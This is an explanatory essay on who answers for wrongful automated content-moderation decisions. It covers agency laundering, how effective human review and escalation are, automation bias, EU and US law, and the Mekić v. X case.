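A notice that reads "Our advanced safety technology found that your account sells weapons" could complete all five. It presents the closure of Nora's account as a discovery about her and doesn't mention the manager, the threshold or the thousand expected mistakes. She might dispute the finding without learning that there was also a choice she could question.

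Using a program is not laundering in itself. If the notice explained that the company had chosen to close accounts automatically, that it expected about one closure in twenty to be wrong, and how to reach somebody who could justify this, the fourth and fifth parts would be missing. Rubel and colleagues find the same difference in real cases. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let advertisers target a group called "Jew hater" and suggested other categories to make the audience larger. Facebook said that algorithms had created the categories and that it had never anticipated this use. The researchers call that laundering, because it directed attention to the algorithms and away from the company's decision to run them with so little supervision. They clear the courts of laundering in a Wisconsin case about software that estimates the risk of reoffending,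 because the state's supreme court required judges to have independent reasons for a sentence. Judges therefore couldn't shift responsibility for their sentences to the software.

A company can launder its agency by talking of a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues imagine a toy company whose learning robot knocks over a child. If the company says that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, it draws attention away from its decision to sell a heavy, unpredictable toy without proper tests. Nora's platform could truthfully say that nobody could have predicted the closure of her account, even though it did predict a thousand closures like hers. A company can also launder its agency through a person, such as a reviewer it puts in place to take the blame for a system she can't really control.

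Rubel and colleagues leave open whether there are genuine gaps in responsibility, and their concept doesn't settle the question. Their definition applies only to a party that is already responsible, so anyone who thinks the platform wasn't responsible will deny that it had anything to launder.

### Could the software be responsible?

According to the sentence on the IBM page, the program itself cannot be held accountable, but some philosophers are less sure. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström, who pointed out in an argument about military robots that people already tend to see highly autonomous machines as responsible. Hellström added that some systems learn from rewards and penalties, which affect them somewhat as praise and blame affect people.

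List (2021) argues more generally that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world. If a company can be responsible without having a mind like a person's, it seems arbitrary to exclude software just because it isn't human. List tentatively concludes that an AI system might qualify as a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He treats consciousness as a separate matter. A conscious system might deserve a stronger moral status, but he considers that possibility very hypothetical.

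Goetze replies to Hellström that retraining a program, like retraining a dangerous dog, may change its behaviour but doesn't hold anyone responsible. The reply draws on Peter Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a member of the moral community, whom we can resent or forgive, and treating something as an object to manage. Goetze also considers programs that follow moral rules, and argues that following them is not enough without the capacity to reflect on them critically.

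Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject List's parallel in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, arguing that companies and AI agents differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model. One difference in Nora's case is that the company consists partly of people who can understand what it means to lose a livelihood, and it has money to compensate her. The program that closed her account has no such understanding and no money. It turns pictures into scores, and nothing in it represents the harm a mistake does to her.

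A language model is a harder case than this classifier. Nora could tell it that the rule allows kitchen knives, and it might agree and reverse the decision. It would then be responding to reasons, at least outwardly, and Goetze's comparison with a dog doesn't capture that well. But it may not understand those reasons, and it has nothing of its own with which to make amends.

If Kiener is right that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, a morally responsible program would also owe Nora an answer, but everyone else, including the people at the platform, would owe her as much as before.

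### Who answers for what

Cooper and colleagues recommend deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In Nora's case, the fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party controlled and could have found out. The company owes her a repair no matter who was at fault, because it chose to run the system and only it can reopen the account. The people and firms in the table below should each explain their part in the closure, but each is to blame only if something like the fault in the last column occurred.

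| Who | What they answer for | When they would be to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Rule writers | What the rule forbids and how clearly it states its exceptions | They knew that people sell kitchen knives and left the exception vague |
| Model developers | The training pictures, the tests and the known weaknesses of the program | They never tested things the rule allows, or kept quiet about bad results |
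| Threshold setters | The balance between weapon sellers missed and innocent accounts closed | They ignored the expected number of wrongful closures, or a much higher risk for one group |
| Executives | The decision to close accounts automatically, and the money and staff for appeals | They launched the program without adequate tests, or refused affordable precautions |
| Vendors | An honest description of what their model can and can't do | They hid its limits, or sold it for a use they knew it was unfit for |

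## Does human review make automated decisions accountable?

Nora's platform could promise that a person will check its program's decisions. Whether that gives her someone who can answer for a wrongful closure depends on when that person gets involved and what they can find out and change.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. The overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the job. The first two correspond roughly to the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires. The other two are easy to overlook, but a reviewer who is exhausted, or who loses her bonus if she slows down, may approve a closure even though she had the photographs and could have stopped it.

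### Four places for a person

The platform might have a reviewer approve every closure before it takes effect. She can stop a particular closure but can't change the rule or the threshold, and she knows only what her screen shows her in the time she has. If the reviewer had ten minutes and could see that the knives were for kitchens, Nora can fairly ask her to explain her decision. If the reviewer had fifteen seconds and only a score of 0.93, she could say little. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps each decision may provide worse oversight than someone who takes no part in most decisions but really monitors the system and can intervene.

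Alternatively, the program decides the clear cases and people see only the uncertain ones. *HateBuffer* (2025) gives YouTube and Spotify as examples of platforms that hold ambiguous comments for a human moderator. This reviewer has more time for each case and can answer for her decisions, but not for the posts that never reached her. For those posts, Nora would have to ask whoever decided what counts as uncertain.

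A reviewer who hears appeals may know more about a case than anyone else, because the user can tell her what the program missed. She can reopen the account or explain why she won't, so she is answerable for the outcome of the appeal. But she gets the case only after the harm has begun, and she never sees the cases of users who don't complain.

Finally, an auditor can check a sample of the program's past decisions. She probably won't see Nora's account, but she may notice that the program closes the accounts of one knife maker in five. If the company lets her change the threshold or suspend the system, she can answer for its continued use. If she can only write reports, she can answer for their contents, but the executives who read them must answer for what the company does in response.

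### How a program decides what to pass on

Sending uncertain cases to people is called escalation. It requires the program to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model judges whether a post breaks a rule. It can answer yes, no, that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the rule is.
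2. The system collects signs of uncertainty, such as the probability the model gave its answer, how close the runner-up came, and how confident the model says it is.
3. A second, much simpler model turns these signs into an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It has learned to do so from past answers that people had marked right or wrong.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the answer stands. If not, a reviewer gets the post.

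Where to put the threshold depends on costs. If reviewers always correct the mistakes they see, a review is worth paying for when

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

If a review costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $5, the platform should escalate any decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at Zefr, set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when errors drive customers away. That figure is sensible for a company's budget, but it leaves out the harm to the user. A platform that used it might hardly ever review accounts like Nora's, since losing one knife seller costs it almost nothing.

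The researchers tested nine models on English texts and short videos. The clearest gain was for GPT-4o mini on texts, where it got 150 of about 900 decisions wrong. A standard method, which uses only the gap between the model's two most likely answers, sent 331 decisions to reviewers, while the new method sent 148. Based on the published accuracy scores, reviewers would have received about 117 of the wrong decisions under the standard method and 105 under the new one. With either method, about 6% of the decisions left to the model would have been wrong, compared with 17% without human review, but the new method needed less than half as many reviews.

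The study also reports that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38. The $38 figure understates what the platform would pay, because the formula subtracts the money saved when reviewers catch mistakes. Reviews and remaining mistakes would together cost roughly $120. Trusting the model every time would cost $127, so at these prices review saves only about $7.

On videos, the new method cut reviews from 90 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and lowered the expected cost. But the scores imply that reviewers would have seen only about 8 of the model's 45 mistakes. A company could reasonably call that system efficient, but it would mislead users if it told them that people check the doubtful cases.

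### Confident mistakes

Escalating low-confidence decisions to human reviewers doesn't catch the errors a model makes with high confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing safety tests. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, was right about 54% of the time, and its confidence was about 37 percentage points too high.

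Engineers can correct much of this by dividing a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. In Hu's tests, this made the gap between confidence and accuracy 2.8 to 6 times smaller. The correction matters to a platform that escalates every post below, say, 80% confidence. But it doesn't change the order of the posts, so a platform that can review only the 500 least certain posts in every thousand would send its reviewers the same 500 as before.

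Hu measured how well each model's confidence predicted its mistakes. Sending reviewers the half of the items that a model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for every model. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. Out of 1,000 items, reviewers would receive about 130 of that model's 173 mistakes, and about 40 would go unreviewed. Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo 2 7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong.

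These models are small and much less capable than the ones large platforms now use. Half is also a very large share to review. For a million posts, reviewing that share would take one commercial moderator more than 300 shifts at the usual pace. Neither Hu nor Bachar and colleagues tested any reviewers, so their results show how many mistakes would reach a person but not how many that person would correct.

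Organisations can limit the mistakes that go through unseen by using audits to decide which answers to escalate to human reviewers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts first evaluate some of a system's answers. The organisation then uses their evaluations to choose an escalation rule that keeps the error rate among automatically released answers below a limit. ClueBot NG's operators similarly start from a limit on wrongful reverts.

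### Why reviewers agree with the machine

A reviewer who receives a wrong recommendation may accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Researchers have found it in aviation and medical diagnosis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked their other instruments less when the automation was present.

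The way a platform organises the work can make this worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some of them also had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, which led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Moderation is fairly similar, since commercial moderators in India were more inclined to choose whichever action took fewer clicks. *Power Echoes* (2026), which is about moderation, cites earlier findings that moderators rely too much on algorithmic suggestions.

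A reviewer is usually right to agree with a good program, which makes its mistakes hard to spot. If a program is wrong about 2% of the time, a reviewer who handles 1,500 items in a shift must find 30 mistakes among 1,470 correct recommendations. Because mistakes are rare, she also has the least practice with the cases where she is needed most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the general problem the irony of automation, in which people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable.

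But people don't always defer. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, describes how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened child abuse reports with the help of a risk score, overrode many of its errors. They also had the details of each report, whereas a moderator may have only the post and the program's output.

### Are a person and a program better than either alone?

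Even an attentive reviewer can make things worse by overruling correct decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. They fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

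The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One team of researchers found both effects with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

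If that is right, human review should help most with harassment and other posts that depend on context, and could do harm where a program already performs better than hurried reviewers. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made every final decision, so they provide little evidence about escalation, where the program decides some cases and a person decides the others.

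Newer studies differ on whether people working with AI do better than AI alone. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with AI advice and got 66% right, while the AI alone got 70%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with AI help got 81.7% right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI for each question gave about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI responses people saw, so much of their contribution was probably choosing between the two. A platform might get a similar benefit by showing reviewers two independent verdicts instead of one.

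Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether an answer had been right. Their reanalysis found that combinations of people and AI tended to beat either alone when participants received both the AI's explanations and this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. No experiment had varied the feedback directly, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But feedback plausibly matters, because someone who never learns which explanations were misleading can't tell a good one from a merely fluent one.

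### When review protects the system

Human reviewers can protect a company from blame even if they miss many of a program's mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies assume that people can do it, which makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Instead of having to show that its algorithm works, an agency can point to the employee who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee.

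Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. Green was writing about governments, and private platforms have no equivalent of this approval, but the demand for justification and evidence can easily be applied to them. A platform that defends its program by saying people check it ought to know how many wrong decisions those people reverse.

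Platforms have this problem too. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green, commenting on Gmail account bans, pointed out that the people overseeing such decisions have many cases to review and little time. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats Green's warning for automated decisions more widely, and its title suggests a comparison with companies that exaggerate their environmental record.

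The argument applies only to human review that nobody has tested. If a company can show that its reviewers catch most of the program's mistakes, their presence is a good reason to trust the system more.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Elish's examples are accidents in which the operator had limited control but received most of the blame.

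In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down after a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators made it worse by shutting off the backup pumps. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the people who designed the control room.

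In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking away from the road. Elish argues that Uber gave her a job people are known to do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over instantly when it fails.

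Suppose a moderation program recommends closing Nora's account, and a reviewer has fifteen seconds to decide. She sees a blade, a score of 0.93 and a button marked "confirm", and she presses it. The platform can now truthfully tell Nora that a trained member of staff reviewed her case. If an audit later finds the mistake, it may go on the reviewer's record, even though she didn't choose the threshold or her time limit and nobody told her that the program does badly on kitchen knives.

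The comparison has limits. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people want to know at once who was in charge. The public rarely learns a moderator's name, so outsiders tend to blame the platform. The reviewer is more likely to be blamed inside the company, through a lower accuracy score or a lost bonus, while the company leaves the threshold unchanged. Some operators also deserve part of the blame, such as a reviewer who had ten minutes, saw the word "kitchen" in every listing and confirmed the closure anyway.

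### What an appeal can add

Appeals avoid some of these problems because they add information the program never had. Nora can explain that she sells to cooks and send a link to her shop. Better confidence estimates could not have supplied these facts, because the photograph doesn't contain them.

Appeals can also expose mistakes that the program makes repeatedly. If the platform records why it reverses each closure, thirty successful appeals from knife makers in one month will stand out, even if each looked like an isolated mistake to the reviewer who handled it. Escalation would miss this pattern if the program was confident each time, because it would not have sent those cases to a reviewer.

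An appeal also gives the user someone to address. Green is sceptical of human oversight but recognises that people can consider context and that reviewing a decision can be part of due process. A person who tells Nora why her account stays closed gives her a reason she can dispute and accepts some responsibility for it. Some laws entitle users to this kind of human review, and Meta has said it will keep using people to handle appeals from users who lose their accounts.

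The benefit of an appeal depends on whether the reviewer judges the case independently. If she sees the program's score first, she may defer to it as the first reviewer would. A language model may also have written the summary she reads, and Kath and colleagues describe using such models to audit the whole system. A model that missed the word "kitchen" when it made the decision may miss it again when it summarizes the case or audits the system.

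### What reviewers need

Review does more than shift blame if reviewers have enough time, information and authority, and if their decisions feed back into the system. A company can check each of these conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes ways to check them for people who review AI's work in software development, and most of these methods would suit moderation.

Review time is the simplest condition to check. The company can measure how long a competent person needs to judge a case properly and compare that with how long reviewers actually spend. At ten minutes per account, a reviewer could handle 48 closures in an eight-hour shift. If the company can't afford enough reviewers to work at that pace, it should admit that the closures are automatic, because a person who clicks through 1,500 of them in a shift contributes almost nothing to the decisions and mainly serves to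 take the blame.

The reviewer needs the account's history, the exact rule with its exceptions, and the program's known weaknesses. She should also record her own judgement before she sees the program's recommendation. If she has already written "kitchen knives, allowed", a score of 0.93 is less likely to change her mind, and the company can later compare her verdict with the program's.

A reviewer's authority to overturn a decision means little if she loses money by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers suffer no career penalty for overriding a system, and that companies audit a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with it. Counting overrides is also useful. Suppose an audit finds that 8% of the program's recommendations are wrong, but reviewers overturn only 1%. Even if every override is correct, they are catching only an eighth of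 the mistakes. The platform could also add accounts it knows to be innocent to the review queue and count how many closures the reviewers stop. Someone should also be able to suspend automatic closures, so that a reviewer who sees five knife makers wrongly flagged in one morning can do more than overturn each decision separately.

Feedback has to reach both the reviewers and the system. Reviewers need to learn which of their decisions were wrong, which is easy for kitchen knives and much harder for sarcastic posts, where even experts disagree. The system needs different fixes for different mistakes. If the language model in Bachar and colleagues' study classifies the evidence as inconclusive, a senior reviewer can look at the case, but if it classifies the rule as inconclusive, the policy staff should rewrite the rule. Reopening Nora's account corrects one mistake, but the program will keep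 closing similar accounts until engineers retrain it or a manager moves the threshold. Reviewers can't do either, so the people who receive their reports must be accountable for whether anything changes.

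## Whom do the law and oversight bodies hold answerable?

The main laws on content moderation don't treat software as a party. European law places duties on the "provider" of a service and on the "controller" of personal data, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. American law deals with the liability of the company that runs the service. If a program wrongly closes a user's account, any legal responsibility therefore falls on the company. The manager who chose the program's threshold for closing accounts and the reviewer who confirmed the decision are seldom part of the case.

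### What a European platform must tell a user

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users several ways to get an answer from a platform. Under Article 17, when a platform hides a post, withholds payments or closes an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules, it must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, name the law or rule, and explain how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or deciding what to do about it. Bulk spam is exempt.

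The platform doesn't have to reveal its threshold or how many wrongful closures it expects. A notice could therefore comply with Article 17 and still be a case of agency laundering.

Under Article 20, Nora has at least six months to complain free of charge. A program may make the first decision alone, but the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a complaint, but it requires diligence, which a reviewer who confirmed every verdict within seconds would be unlikely to show. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

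If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The body can't force the platform to reopen her account, but a court can. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies, but they must still give reasons.

### The error rates that platforms publish

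Article 15 of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to publish "the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, as well as the indicators of accuracy discussed earlier. The table gives error rates calculated from the figures that Trujillo and colleagues compared for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | All decisions that were wrong | Actions that were wrong | Violations missed |
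|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0% | 4% | 48% |
| Instagram | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 2% | 13% |
| Pinterest | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Snapchat | 16% | 6% | 5% |
| TikTok | 8.2% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| X | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.85% |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the platforms. If TikTok's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 96% of the posts it tested its software on must have broken a rule, so we would learn very little from them about how the software handles ordinary videos. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts. If 6% of a system's actions are wrong and it misses 5% of violations, at most about 10% of its decisions can be wrong, but Snapchat's figure is 16%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or kinds of content.

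The largest platforms must also break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages, which could show whether speakers of smaller languages get worse moderation. Only Facebook and Instagram did this for all 24. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Platforms' disclosures of automation are no more dependable. Platforms must send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, and the eight platforms sent about 630 million in those six months. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it reportedly made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.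 Users therefore can't safely rely on these labels to tell whether a person reviewed their posts.

Someone outside the company therefore has to check the figures. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, which Zornetta considers one of the Act's most significant innovations. So far the audits have done little to establish how accurate moderation is. According to Davy, the platforms' reports on the risks they pose, and the audits of those reports, rarely include measurements that would let outsiders judge whether the safeguards work.

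### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Dispute bodies can report how often they overturn a platform's decisions. That rate covers only the cases people brought, as does the success rate of appeals to the platform itself.

Suppose that Nora's platform closes 20,000 accounts in a year and 1,000 of the closures are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Sixty owners appeal to a dispute body, which decides every case correctly. Fifty of them are innocent and the other ten sold weapons, so the body overturns 83% of the closures it reviews. If 450 weapon sellers had appealed instead of ten, the overturn rate would have been 10%, even though the program had made the same mistakes.

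Other things affect the rate too. A platform can reverse its decision before the body rules, which removes its most obvious mistakes from the count. A body may also rule for the user because the platform never supplied the post, which shows that the platform didn't cooperate, not that the program was wrong. Where the rule is vague, the body may read it differently.

Overturn rates are still useful because disputes, like appeals, can expose repeated mistakes. Davy quotes a group of experts who advised Facebook in 2019 to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but not to use this as its only public measure of accuracy.

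### The right to refuse an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

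Nora has a fairly good argument that losing the account she sells through affects her significantly, though someone who has a single joke removed probably doesn't. The platform would reply that it can't run its service without automatic closures, and the outcome might depend on whether "necessary" means that there is no other way to run it or just that automatic closures are much cheaper.

Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily exempt a company from Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally made the decision. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.93 that reviewers almost always confirm might count as the decision to close Nora's account.

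In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may make such decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would settle Nora's dispute largely in the platform's favour. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

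The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the governments had agreed their position on the wider package. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. So the original Article 22 still applied then.

### Danny Mekić against X

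A Dutch case shows how these rights work in practice. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and doctoral student in Amsterdam, posted on X about criticism of European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged it, and his account and posts stopped appearing in searches. Hiding a user without telling him is known as shadowbanning. Mekić found out only because other users told him they couldn't find him. Five days later X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

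He asked X for his data and an explanation, and X referred him to parts of its privacy policy. X took three months to tell him which post had caused the restriction. He sued twice, representing himself, and won both cases in July 2024.

In the data protection case, X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict the user's account. A decision is solely automated unless a person assesses the restriction, has the authority to change it and takes all the relevant information into account. These are close to the conditions that make human review worthwhile.

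The court also found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly. He used the account to promote himself professionally, and a link to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him if X had reported him to NCMEC. X denied reporting him, and the court saw no good evidence that it had. The court ordered X to give him information he could use to contest the decision, including the factors behind it, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

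The court faulted X for failing to inform the user, but not for restricting his account to investigate. It accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform. The judgment therefore gives users a right to know about an automated mistake and contest it, but it doesn't establish that making the mistake was unlawful.

A day later, in the second case, the court found breaches of the DSA. Golunova (2024), in *[NL] District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, explains that X's first two replies were too vague to count as a statement of reasons and that its help centre didn't let users communicate with it effectively. X had relied on a term that let it suspend paid services at any time without giving a reason, and the court held that term to be unfair. The court awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, to cover the days when his paid subscription didn't give his posts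 the promised priority. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, called this the first award of damages under the Act, as far as he knew.

X handed over notes from Guano, its internal record of the actions taken on an account, but blacked out large parts of them as trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal then read the full notes. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court rejected most of X's claims because X had pointed only to general risks. X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because the times might help bot operators work out how fast its defences respond.

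The appeal judgment came in April 2026, two and a half years after the five-day restriction. Few users would go to that trouble, but the answers Mekić obtained may help others. In an expert opinion written for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) describe a similar 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which gives people a right to an explanation, in terms a layperson can understand, of how an automated decision about them was made. A company need not disclose its mathematical formula, but a general description of its algorithm is not enough. They add that if X tells a user only that their account broke the rules, without saying where, when or why, the user cannot contest the decision.

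Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent found that Meta had not told a user that it was making automated decisions about him or how those decisions worked.

### Two kinds of immunity in the United States

American users have much less legal recourse. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms whether they leave a post up or take it down.

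Under the first protection, nobody may treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. In 1995 an unknown person posted ads on AOL for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that he couldn't sue AOL for acting too slowly. He could have sued whoever wrote the posts, but he never found out who that was.

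Under the second protection, a platform isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Courts have often used the first protection, which doesn't mention good faith, to dismiss lawsuits over removals too, because they regard deciding what to take down as part of publishing. Neither protection depends on whether a person or a program made the decision. Nora would therefore probably lose a claim for her month's income in an American court, however careless the manager had been.

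The immunity doesn't apply to federal crimes or copyright claims, for instance. A company can also make itself answerable by making a promise. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs. A Yahoo executive promised to have them removed, but they stayed up. In 2009 an appeals court rejected Barnes's negligence claim but let her sue over the promise. This resembles Kiener's suggestion that someone should volunteer to answer for a harm, except that in American law there may be no duty until someone volunteers.

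### Is a machine's choice the owner's choice?

The US Constitution protects platforms too. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain removals to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because they hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts according to a platform's own standards is expression, which the First Amendment protects from government interference.

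Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but asked in a separate opinion whether this holds when software selects the content. If a platform's owners decide to remove posts that support a certain view and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But the owners might instead "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it simply to remove hateful content. Barrett left open whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a language model then determines what is hateful, but she thought the technology might weaken the link between a removal and anyone's right to speak.

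The answer plausibly depends on how much the owners decided. If they wrote 26,000 words of policy, tested the model against it and corrected its mistakes, the model's removals express their judgement about as well as a contractor's removals would. If they gave the model only a one-word instruction, they left most of the judgement to it. Majumdar and colleagues' tests of short and detailed prompts suggest that this difference matters.

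X's argument in Amsterdam concerned nearly the same question, but the incentives differ. X said that the decision was human because people had designed the system. The court rejected this, which gave X duties towards Mekić. An American platform would also want to call the model's choices its own, because otherwise it might lose a constitutional defence against regulation. Neither answer to Barrett's question would make the software responsible, because she was asking whether the owners could claim a right, not whether they could disown the result.

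A platform that claims its algorithm's choices as its own expression can also lose immunity for them. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok to proceed, brought by a mother whose ten-year-old daughter had died after the app's algorithm recommended videos of a dangerous "challenge". Following *Moody*, the court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's expression. Other appeals courts have applied the immunity to recommendations, so this view may not prevail.

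### Standards without legal force

Other bodies ask more of platforms than the law does but can't compel them. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, while its advice on policy isn't binding. It responded within days to Meta's announcement in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to reviewers. But they wanted Meta to:

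- audit its models regularly on their actual performance and use the results to retrain them with human involvement
- explain how it aligns the models with human rights standards
- publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones
- accept independent oversight while the change takes place, which the Board offered to provide

The two percentages that Meta gave the press later that year fall well short of the third request.

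The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups relaunched in 2021, state that companies should use automated processes to remove content or suspend accounts only when there is "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". This condition applies whether or not people review the decisions, so a company can't meet it by adding human reviewers to an unreliable program.

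"Confidence" here means justified confidence in the process, not the score a program gives to one post. A classifier can give a 93% confidence score to the label "sells weapons" for Nora's post even if nobody has tested it on kitchen knives. The Principles don't specify how much confidence is enough, and probably no single number would work, because the level needed depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

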